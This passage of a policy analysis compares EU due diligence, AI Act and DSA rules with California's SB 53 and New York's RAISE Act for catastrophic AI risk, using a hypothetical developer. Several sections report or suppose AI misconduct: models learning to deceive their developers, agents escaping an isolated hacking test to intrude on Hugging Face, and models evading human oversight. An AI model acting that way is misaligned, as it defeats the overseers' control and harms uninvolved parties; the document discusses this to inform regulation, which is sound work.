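The German legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, whom Brunk quotes, thinks it unrealistic to expect exploited workers in Asia to sue in Europe. Lack of information, lack of money and psychological strain would deter nearly all of them. Griffin and Fornasari add that a claimant would find it extremely hard to prove that proper due diligence would have prevented the harm. A rich company can use this uncertainty to prolong the case. Even a successful claim for damages would not remove the causes of the harm, such as low purchase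 prices.

Companies also object that a multinational may face different liability rules in each country where its suppliers work. It could respond by leaving a risky country, or by recording less about the dangers it finds, because a court might order it to disclose its assessment.

Wagner's objection applies mainly to people who sue alone. The moderators' lawsuits in Kenya show that low-paid workers do go to court when they can act together with outside support, though such cases can take a long time. Losing the EU rule on unions and NGOs is therefore a more serious weakness than losing a common definition of fault, which would not have helped a worker who could not afford to sue.

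Lawsuits for damages also work best when the harm has already happened, the victims know who caused it and the company can pay. People cannot claim damages today for an attack that a model might one day help terrorists carry out. A court can sometimes stop a breach before it injures anyone, but the CSDDD guarantees injunctions only as part of its rules on civil claims, and the AI Act gives individuals no right to demand that a developer test its model.

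## Have the EU's simplification laws removed the overlap?

The simplification laws have removed little of the overlap. They took many companies out of the CSDDD's scope and postponed parts of the AI Act, but did little to help a company covered by several laws combine its compliance work. The EU simplified its sustainability and digital rules in separate packages. The amendments to the CSDDD do not mention the AI Act or the DSA, and the AI Omnibus does not mention the CSDDD.

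### The sustainability package

The Commission proposed changing the CSDDD on 26 February 2025, seven months after the directive entered into force. The resulting "stop-the-clock" directive of April 2025 gave member states an extra year to transpose the CSDDD and the largest companies an extra year to comply. Omnibus I, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), then postponed both dates by another year and rewrote many of the duties.

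The 2024 text covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and EUR 450 million in turnover, and foreign companies with the same turnover in the EU. Omnibus I raised the staff threshold to 5,000 and more than tripled the turnover threshold. ClientEarth puts the reduction in scope at about 70%, using estimates from the research organisation SOMO. SOMO had counted just under 3,400 corporate groups based in the EU under the old thresholds and estimates that about 997 remain. The first count covered only groups based in the EU, so it is a weaker guide to how many foreign technology companies dropped out.

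The higher thresholds end the overlap for some developers. For example, the 2024 text of the CSDDD would have covered an American company with EUR 900 million in EU turnover that trains a model above the AI Act's compute threshold. Now only the AI Act covers it. Nothing changes for Ostrander, which is far above both the old and new thresholds, or for the frontier laboratory with 300 employees, which was already below the old one.

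Omnibus I also reduced the duties of companies that remain covered. They must check their measures every five years instead of every year, and no longer have to end a relationship with a harmful supplier as a last resort. The law also removed consumers, campaign groups and national human rights institutions from the definition of stakeholders, and abolished the EU-wide ground of civil liability.

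Omnibus I also removed the duty to adopt a climate plan compatible with the Paris Agreement and make best efforts to carry it out, which the 2024 text would have imposed on Ostrander. For a company with large data centres, this deletion may matter more. Only disclosure under the EU's sustainability reporting rules remains.

By July 2031, the Commission must consider whether to restore the old thresholds and whether high-risk sectors need a separate approach. The directive does not specify which sectors are high-risk.

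### The digital package

The Commission proposed the digital package on 19 November 2025, and part of it became the AI Omnibus. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final text sets fixed delays. The delay is 16 months for hiring software and similar systems, and 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

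The EU has not changed the duties for models with systemic risk. It amended Articles 50 and 56 of the AI Act but not Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules and, in Article 55, the four duties.

The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal implementing act because, according to the preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

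Parliament and the Council are still negotiating the rest of the package, usually called the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the rules on data protection, cookies, data sharing and cybersecurity. The Commission also began a "Digital Fitness Check" in November 2025 to examine how the EU's digital laws work together. It does not appear to have led to a proposal yet. It could deal with the overlap between the AI Act and the DSA, but may well leave out the CSDDD, which is not a digital law.

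### What the packages did to coordinate the laws

The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and also somewhat reduced the overlap between the AI Act and the DSA. Under recital 32, the DSA's risk assessment, safeguards and audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system in a designated service. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The recital concerns AI systems, so it does not replace the assessment of the underlying model under Article 55 of the AI Act.

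Under the recital, the authorities that enforce the two laws should also take account of fines already imposed for the same conduct under "other Union or national rules", a phrase broad enough to include a CSDDD fine. But the recital is not binding and is not addressed to the CSDDD's own supervisors.

However, the same recital lets an authority use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Article 75a(8) of the AI Act is stricter. If the AI Office uses its new powers to collect information about systems, it may use that information only for the purposes of the Act. The Commission therefore probably cannot use Ostrander's confidential model report in a DSA case without Ostrander's consent, even though it enforces both laws. Ostrander might consent to avoid submitting the same tests twice.

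The packages contain no comparable rules for the CSDDD. The precedence clause in Article 1(3) is unchanged, and according to the preamble to Omnibus I, due diligence processes "complement, rather than replace" more specific legal duties. The legislature therefore seems to have expected companies to comply with both.

The EU removed duplication elsewhere. A bank that must assess how a credit-scoring system affects fundamental rights can now reuse parts of its data protection assessment in that work. By August 2027, the Commission must decide where equivalent product-safety rules can limit some of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Similar provisions could have linked the CSDDD to the AI Act and the DSA.

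### Could a member state still require due diligence for AI?

Article 4 of the CSDDD bans national due diligence rules that diverge from the directive, and Omnibus I widened that ban. In 2024 it covered only the duty to identify harm and the general duties to prevent and end it. It now covers almost the whole due diligence process.

Member states can also now reduce protection more easily, because they may adjust their existing due diligence laws, particularly their scope, to match the directive. The threshold in Germany's 2021 law has been 1,000 employees in Germany since 2024, and Germany could now raise it to the directive's 5,000.

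The ban exempts national rules that are "more specific in terms of the objective or the field covered", including rules on "specific products, services or situations". Recital 38 of Omnibus I mentions "emerging specific risks", which describes many AI risks well. The recital allows national rules on "specific sectors of activity", but then excludes those "regulating due diligence in an entire sector". The most sensible reading of the two together is that a state may regulate a particular harm in a sector, but not due diligence across the whole sector.

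The exception in the CSDDD does not override the AI Act or the DSA. The AI Act's first recital says that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it expressly authorises them to. The DSA similarly leaves little room for extra national duties on matters it covers. Four invented national laws show how the limits would combine:

| National law | Article 4 of the CSDDD | Other EU law |
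|---|---|---|
| All AI developers must follow a stricter due diligence process | Probably forbidden, because it regulates a whole sector | The AI Act may also prevent it |
| Companies that buy the labelling of violent images must limit workers' daily exposure | Probably allowed, because it concerns a specific service and harm | Few obstacles, because the AI Act does not regulate labellers' working conditions |
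| Developers must investigate customers who want a model for mass surveillance | Probably allowed, because it concerns a specific situation | The AI Act may prevent it as a restriction on marketing |
| Developers must test models for help with biological weapons | Possibly allowed, because it concerns a specific product | Article 55 already covers the risk, and only the Commission enforces it |

A member state therefore has the most freedom to protect data labellers and the least to add its own model tests.

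A member state could also apply the CSDDD's ordinary duties to smaller companies, because Article 4 does not prevent it from changing the thresholds in Article 2. If the frontier laboratory had its registered office in France, a French law of this kind could cover it. A law that lowered the threshold only for AI developers would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, since a court might treat it as due diligence for an entire sector.

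### What companies asked for

Companies could cite the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, which called the EU's due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". The preamble to Omnibus I quotes the report. The best-known requests from companies were for delay or repeal. In July 2025, the leaders of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, including its rules for general-purpose models. In October, the heads of Siemens and TotalEnergies asked France and Germany to have the CSDDD abolished.

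BusinessEurope made the requests that deal most directly with duplication. Companies have received only part of what they wanted:

| Request | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the CSDDD | Refused, but the EU narrowed the directive and postponed it by two years |
| Pause the AI Act for two years | Delays of 12 or 16 months for high-risk systems, none for general-purpose models |
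| Let companies reuse assessments made under other laws | Some reuse within digital law, no express rule for the CSDDD |
| Avoid double sanctions | A recital on taking earlier fines into account, addressed to authorities under the AI Act and the DSA |
| Explain which law takes precedence | Possible in the Commission's CSDDD guidelines, planned for early 2027 |

Repealing or delaying requirements was simpler than letting companies reuse an assessment, partly because the EU could do it by changing one law at a time. To allow reuse, the EU has to decide when an authority enforcing one law must accept work done for another.

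### Did the EU cut protection without evidence?

ClientEarth objects that the Commission weakened the CSDDD without a proper impact assessment or meaningful consultation. It also argues that size is a poor guide to harm, since the UN principles apply to companies of every size. Nele Meyer, director of the European Coalition for Corporate Justice (ECCJ), accused governments of giving in to "foreign political interference and corporate lobbying", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ECCJ publishes preliminary legal analysis of watered-down CSDDD after final Council approval*.

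The strongest evidence for the complaint about procedure comes from Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In November 2025 she found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three sets of urgent proposals, including Omnibus I. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* describes these failings in the case of Omnibus I:

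- The Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.
- It did not fully justify the urgency to the public or document why it departed from its internal rules on law-making.
- It kept no clear record of checking whether the proposal was consistent with EU climate goals.

The Commission maintained that its internal rules are not legally binding, but the Ombudsman held that an institution should follow its own rules. Her recommendations could not stop or annul the law, and Parliament and the Council adopted Omnibus I three months later. She welcomed the Commission's reply in February 2026 and closed the case on 23 June, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman welcomes Commission's constructive reply to urgent decision making findings* (2026). In a press release on that decision, ClientEarth complained that the "reality checks" the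 Commission now often uses instead of ordinary consultations give large lobbies too much weight.

The finding shows that the Commission prepared the proposal badly, but not that the changes will lead to more harm. Nobody can observe that yet because the CSDDD has never applied to a company. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the package simplifies the rules while preserving their objectives, which is equally untested. A proper impact assessment could have estimated how much work a company covered by the CSDDD, the AI Act and the DSA would have to do twice.

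### Which documents could Ostrander reuse?

A list of Ostrander's main documents gives a rough idea of how much of its work overlaps:

| Document | Main purpose | Other use | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests on hacking and persuasion | Model report under the AI Act | DSA assessment; the CSDDD if the model's design counts as Ostrander's own operations | Find out how search users are affected; consult the people at risk |
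| Yearly assessment of the search engine | DSA | AI Act, for the AI system that writes search answers; CSDDD, for users' rights | Assess the model's other uses; provide remedies |
| Data protection assessment of the hiring tool | GDPR | High-risk rules in the AI Act; CSDDD | Test for errors and bias; handle complaints |
| File on the Kenyan labelling contractor | CSDDD | AI Act, for details of how the contractor labelled the training data | Nearly all the technical documentation |
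| Notes from consulting staff about AI at work | CSDDD | Evidence that Ostrander informed workers as the AI Act requires | Little, if the notice came before the system was in use |
| Annual due diligence statement | CSDDD | None needed if EU sustainability reporting rules already apply | None in that case |

The first three rows contain real duplication, because Ostrander would present much of the same evidence to different authorities. It can reuse that evidence for the CSDDD without a new law, because Article 8(3) already entitles companies to use "appropriate resources, including independent reports". But Ostrander has no assurance that a national supervisor will accept a test designed for the AI Office. The Commission could use its non-binding guidelines to recommend that supervisors accept such tests.

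The contractor's file shows that the companies' complaint is only partly justified. The AI Office and a CSDDD supervisor would ask different questions about the same labelling, so dropping either inquiry would remove some protection.

Incident reporting is a clearer case of duplication. Suppose thieves copy Ostrander's model parameters and its customers' conversations. The Code of Practice gives Ostrander five days to tell the AI Office. The GDPR normally gives it 72 hours to tell a data protection authority, and the EU's cybersecurity directive (NIS2) may require a first warning to a national authority within 24 hours. The three reports would describe largely the same facts. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would create a single entry point for the GDPR and NIS2 reports but leave the report to the AI Office separate.

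## Does product-level or company-level law suit catastrophic AI risk better?

Company-level law better covers dangers that arise inside a developer before it releases a model, while product-level law better covers dangers that tests of a model can reveal, and also binds small developers. The CSDDD is poorly suited to catastrophic risk mainly because the EU wrote it for human rights and supply chains. California and New York have passed laws specifically for this risk, and both laws combine the two approaches.

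### What counts as catastrophic

None of the three EU laws defines catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced general-purpose models, does. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

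- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition broadly matches three of the four risks on the Code of Practice's compulsory list. It leaves out the fourth, harmful manipulation, such as a campaign of fake voters that swings an election, because manipulation doesn't have to injure anyone or damage property.

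### Where each law stands

A law can use a model to decide which companies it covers and still regulate how those companies behave as a whole. The laws therefore do not divide neatly into two groups:

| Law | What brings a company under it | What the duties cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with the code | A model with high-impact capabilities | Each such model, plus a company-wide framework that includes security and the allocation of responsibility |
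| DSA | A designated service | That service, plus the provider's compliance function and management |
| CSDDD | Turnover and, for EU companies, staff | The company, its subsidiaries and its chain of activities |
| SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | How the company manages catastrophic risk, including from its own use of its models |

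### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, makes a detailed case for company-level law. It suggests, for example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI.

Some argue that a model can be dangerous before it is released. During training, a model may learn to deceive its developer, and its later customers will have little chance of noticing. A company might also let an unreleased model trade on financial markets, where its mistakes could affect people who have never used it.

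Other dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than a model's properties. A developer may guard a new training method so badly that a hostile state steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It may hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to catch one. Tests of the model would not reveal these failures.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company. A drug company can rarely make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight by managing it badly. In their view, a developer must likewise keep defending its model against users who try to get round the safeguards and websites designed to trick its agents.

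The comparison with banks works well for models that people use online, but less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot improve the safeguards on copies it no longer controls. Downloadable models are more like medicines, and a check before release matters most for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticise compute thresholds, which they expect to become outdated. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer before replying. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. Caputo (2025) adds that when progress came from training ever larger models, regulators could get warning of it by tracking the resources that training needed. They lose much of that warning if progress comes from other methods.

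Regulators must also decide which operations to count. Suppose a rival of Ostrander uses 8 × 10^24 operations for a model's main training and 1.5 × 10^24 for later training. It also uses 1 × 10^24 to run a "teacher" model that generates examples for the new one:

- without the teacher: 9.5 × 10^24, just below the AI Act's threshold
- with the teacher: 1.05 × 10^25, just above it.

According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), the European Commission supports counting teacher models. But the paper warns that developers could hide a substantial part of their work if the rules let them leave out repeated calculations and abandoned versions.

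The objection to compute thresholds applies less to the AI Act than to a law with a fixed threshold. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and that the Commission can amend the compute threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, which is roughly how the Act uses it.

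A law could instead refer directly to dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for them. The AI Act's compute presumption partly avoids this problem, because a developer cannot escape the presumption by not testing.

Finally, they argue that frontier AI companies change more slowly than their models. Under a company-level law, the regulator would not have to decide whether an update creates a "new" model. It could require each developer to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its models.

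### Objections to company-level law

A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law can already treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. This reply is convincing, and the CSDDD deals with the same problem by adding up the turnover of a whole group.

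The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold. If a small developer can train a model that helps people make biological weapons, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this, but maintain that the largest developers will still create distinctive dangers that justify special rules for them.

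The size of this gap depends on the threshold. Suppose the small frontier laboratory with 300 employees raises $3 billion from investors and spends $1.5 billion of it on research in one year. A $1 billion spending threshold would cover the laboratory, but a turnover threshold like the CSDDD's would not.

Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) raises a broader concern in response to a later post by Ball. It argues that AI consists of several layers and that interventions work in very different ways. If policymakers ignore the layers, any risk can justify sweeping oversight. For instance, a rule on guarding Ostrander's data centres would not make its chatbot safer for children, so a regulator should not use one kind of failure to justify controlling everything the company does. But this is mainly an argument for precise duties, which a company-level law can also contain.

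### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says such escapes sound like science fiction but calls the risks "very much real".

The incident is strong evidence that danger can arise before release. The harm came from a test and did not depend on any customer using the agents, so checks required only at a model's release would have come too late.

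The accident does not show that a law should apply to companies based on their size or spending. A product-level law could also require developers to isolate their tests, if it applied early enough. The same accident could happen at the laboratory with 300 employees, which a company-level law with a high threshold would not cover.

### Does the AI Act reach unreleased models?

The AI Act can apply to some unreleased models, but its limits are unclear. Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. It also applies to companies that put an AI system, such as a model combined with tools and an interface, into service without placing it on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".

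Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that recital 97 connects the two rules. Under the recital, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should be treated as placed on the market. This reading would cover many of the models that companies use internally, because most of them need tools and access to other software. AI agents would fall under the same rules, because the European Commission says the Act's definitions of systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover them.

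The recital also contains an exemption and a limit to it, as the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya shows. The duties should not apply to a developer's own model if:

- it uses the model for "purely internal processes"
- those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others
- they do not affect people's rights.

But according to the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Together, the two sentences suggest that a developer cannot rely on the exemption for its most capable models.

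Article 3(63) leaves a larger gap. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models while developers use them for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer could argue that such a model therefore cannot be a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work, but the article does not contain the word "sole".

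The Act also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled experiments from research aimed at making a product. On that view, the exemption would cover a model that scientists train to deceive in order to study deception, but not one that Ostrander uses to design its next commercial model.

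Four situations at Ostrander illustrate the result:

| Situation | Does the AI Act probably apply? |
|---|---|
| Ostrander runs further tests on a model it already sells in the EU | Yes, because the model is already on the market |
| Staff in Dublin use an unreleased model every day to write code for the search engine | Probably, under Pistillo's reading of recital 97 |
| Researchers outside the EU test a prototype that Ostrander plans to sell in the EU | Doubtful before release, although a signatory promises under the code to manage risks during development |
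| Researchers outside the EU use a model that Ostrander never plans to offer or use in the EU | Probably not, unless they combine it with a system whose output Ostrander uses in the EU |

Whether the AI Act covers the Hugging Face intrusion therefore depends on whether the agents used a model already on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the Act, except testing "in real world conditions". An accidental escape does not fit that exception well, because the developer meant the test to stay in a laboratory.

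The code goes further than the text of the Act. Signatories must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life and continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Recital 114 of the Act likewise calls for measures along the "entire model's lifecycle" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 114*). But the code cannot extend the Act to models it excludes.

Even if the Act covers an unreleased model, the AI Office may know little about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that signatories owe the detailed model report only when they place the model on the market. Before then, the Office mainly receives the general framework and reports of serious incidents. It can ask for more, but it first has to know there is something to ask about.

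The companies' best models may be among those the Office knows least about. Pistillo cites METR's estimate that companies' best internal models are on average about two months ahead of publicly available ones. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

Internal models can also change faster than anyone can test them. Under the code, testers should normally have at least 20 business days to evaluate a model. If Ostrander adjusts an internal model every business day, it will have produced 20 newer versions after 20 days of testing. Ostrander must reassess the model if its earlier safety reasoning no longer holds, but it decides for itself when many small changes add up to an important one.

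### The case for regulating the model

A model has properties that outsiders can test. If Ostrander reports that its model took over a company's network in 12 of 40 attempts, the AI Office can repeat the experiment, but it cannot check in the same way whether Ostrander's managers take safety seriously. Ostrander may also have an excellent risk committee and still release a dangerous model.

Release is also a clear point at which the law can stop a model. This is especially important for models that anyone can download, because the Commission can order a recall later but cannot retrieve copies from people's computers. The AI Act makes limited use of this chance to intervene, because it does not require developers to get approval before release.

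ARI (2026), an advocacy group, says that the Trump administration regularly blocks AI models from being released, using unspecified criteria. If so, a government can control releases even without a detailed statute, but developers cannot know what they must do to get approval. A product-level law could set out the required tests and results in advance.

Another advantage of product-level law is that a specialised regulator can learn a great deal about one kind of product. The AI Office already has evaluators and a scientific panel, whereas the CSDDD's authorities will supervise every industry. But a company-level law for AI developers could have the same advantage if a state chose a specialised regulator to enforce it.

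Product-level law can cover small developers more easily than company-level law can. The AI Act applies to a laboratory with 300 employees because of its model, while a compute threshold spares thousands of companies with ordinary models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls such thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. The article dates from the 2024 debate, before reasoning models had shown how much progress could come from other methods.

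### Can product law protect fundamental rights?

Critics object that product-safety law is badly suited to protecting fundamental rights. A safety engineer can measure the temperature at which a charger catches fire, but there is no comparable way to measure how much privacy people should give up for security. The answer may also differ between a hospital and a police station that use the same software.

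This objection is weaker for catastrophic risk, because nobody disputes that a biological attack on a city would be a disaster. But it still applies to the safeguards. Suppose Ostrander scans every conversation with its chatbot to find people who want to make weapons. A test can show that the scanner finds 95 of 100 dangerous requests, but not whether that result justifies reading the private conversations of 40 million people.

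A company-level law that covered only catastrophic risk could ignore privacy as easily as a product standard could. The CSDDD at least requires a company to consult the people it affects, and its list of rights includes privacy.

### The CSDDD as a tool against catastrophe

The CSDDD fits part of the argument for company-level law well, because it covers a company's own operations anywhere in the world and does not require a product to be on the market. It would therefore apply much more clearly if Ostrander's AI agents escaped from a test in Texas and caused deaths in a hospital than if a customer misused the model.

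The directive's method of setting priorities also favours grave harm. A disaster that could kill thousands would rank very high under its definition of severity. However, it does not specify how to treat a tiny chance of an enormous disaster.

The directive can also improve safety at suppliers. Suppose Ostrander rents a data centre whose operator does not check who enters the building. A thief could walk in and copy a model that helps people make weapons. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires Ostrander to protect the model's physical infrastructure. If the weakness threatened people's lives, the CSDDD would add ways to deal with the operator, from obtaining contractual promises to suspending business.

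These strengths do not make up for the gaps:

- The thresholds measure size. The laboratory with 300 employees is outside the directive even if it trains the most dangerous model in the world.
- The harm must involve a human right or one of the listed environmental rules. Neither of the two main UN covenants contains a general right to property, so a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of equipment without hurting anyone would probably not count.
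- The chain of activities excludes customers' use, which is the most obvious route to a biological attack.
- The fixed interval for checking measures is five years, and the company makes the first judgment on whether a change requires an earlier check.
- Remedy comes after the harm. No company can restore thousands of lives, and the damage could far exceed what it is able to pay.

A future company-level law could avoid most of these gaps by setting a lower threshold, naming the disasters it is meant to prevent and requiring a report every few months. The CSDDD's record would therefore be a poor test of company-level law in general.

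### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

American state laws come closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, as stricter. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the state could have sued for damages if they failed.

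SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get round human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains very similar duties. Kwon and Casper compare the details:

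| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular report on internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | None specific to internal use |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days |
| How the authority learns who is covered | No register | Developers register and renew every two years | Developers notify the Commission of each model |
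| Independent check | None | None | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

The quarterly summaries are the most useful addition from a European point of view, because the authority receives them even if the developer never releases the model. But they are only summaries, and neither law gives the authority the underlying test results or a way to verify what the company says. Both laws require developers to review their assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word.

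SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report an escape like the one in July. Under the statute, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53's compute trigger can also miss a large company. Ostrander's model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU threshold but below California's 10^26. If later training did not bring the total above 10^26, and Ostrander had no larger model, SB 53 would not apply to Ostrander, despite its EUR 200 billion turnover. SB 53 therefore keeps the weakness of compute thresholds that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. A small developer with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations must report incidents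 and publish information about new models, but it does not have to produce the framework or the quarterly summaries.

According to ARI, three states had laws requiring such frameworks by August 2026. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The objection is a fair criticism of the state laws. Article 55 of the AI Act only partly meets it, because the article requires developers to mitigate systemic risks but sets no maximum level of risk.

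California's penalties are also smaller. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Combined designs and their costs

The simplest combination would cover a company if it either trained a model above a compute threshold or spent more than a set amount on advanced AI, and the duties would then apply to the whole company. This would reach both a small laboratory with a powerful model and a large developer whose models remained just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such combined triggers are worth considering but do not examine them in detail.

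The regulator would have to check both computing records and financial accounts. Some companies would also have to report even though they had produced nothing dangerous, such as a company whose billion-dollar research programme had failed. The law could limit this burden by requiring only a short yearly statement until a company's tests revealed a worrying ability.

A second design would keep the AI Act's focus on models but apply it clearly to internal use. Kwon and Casper describe two ways to define which internal use is covered. The law could apply based on what a model does, for example if the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This matches the danger well, but the regulator would have to rely on what the company said. The law could instead apply once the company had used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. That is easier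 to verify, but it would cover some harmless models that run all day and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

Either version could slow research. If Ostrander had to complete a full assessment before every experiment, it might also avoid safety experiments that involve deliberately dangerous models. A less burdensome rule would require secure testing conditions for all experiments and a full assessment only for models that receive access to important systems.

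Other proposals would give more of the work to private bodies. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise it, and companies could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. The organisation could probably update its rules faster than a legislature and recruit experts from the industry. The main dangers are that the largest developers would control it or that its rules would stifle innovation. Lawfare argues that careful design can limit both.

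Under a milder version, developers could choose to have a licensed private verifier check whether they meet safety goals set by the government, and might receive some legal protection in return. Truth on the Market doubts that such verifiers would be independent. The first DSA audits give this doubt some support, because auditors paid by the platforms seldom judged the quality of the risk assessments. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the verifier and paying it from a levy on developers.

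The easiest step for the EU would be to add quarterly reports on internal use to the Code of Practice, which would not require new legislation. If 15 developers each sent four reports a year, the AI Office would receive 60. A team of 36 could probably read them, although it could not investigate every claim. The reports would also have to include test results, because leaving them out is the main weakness of the American summaries. Developers that have not signed the code, such as Meta and DeepSeek, would not have to send reports.
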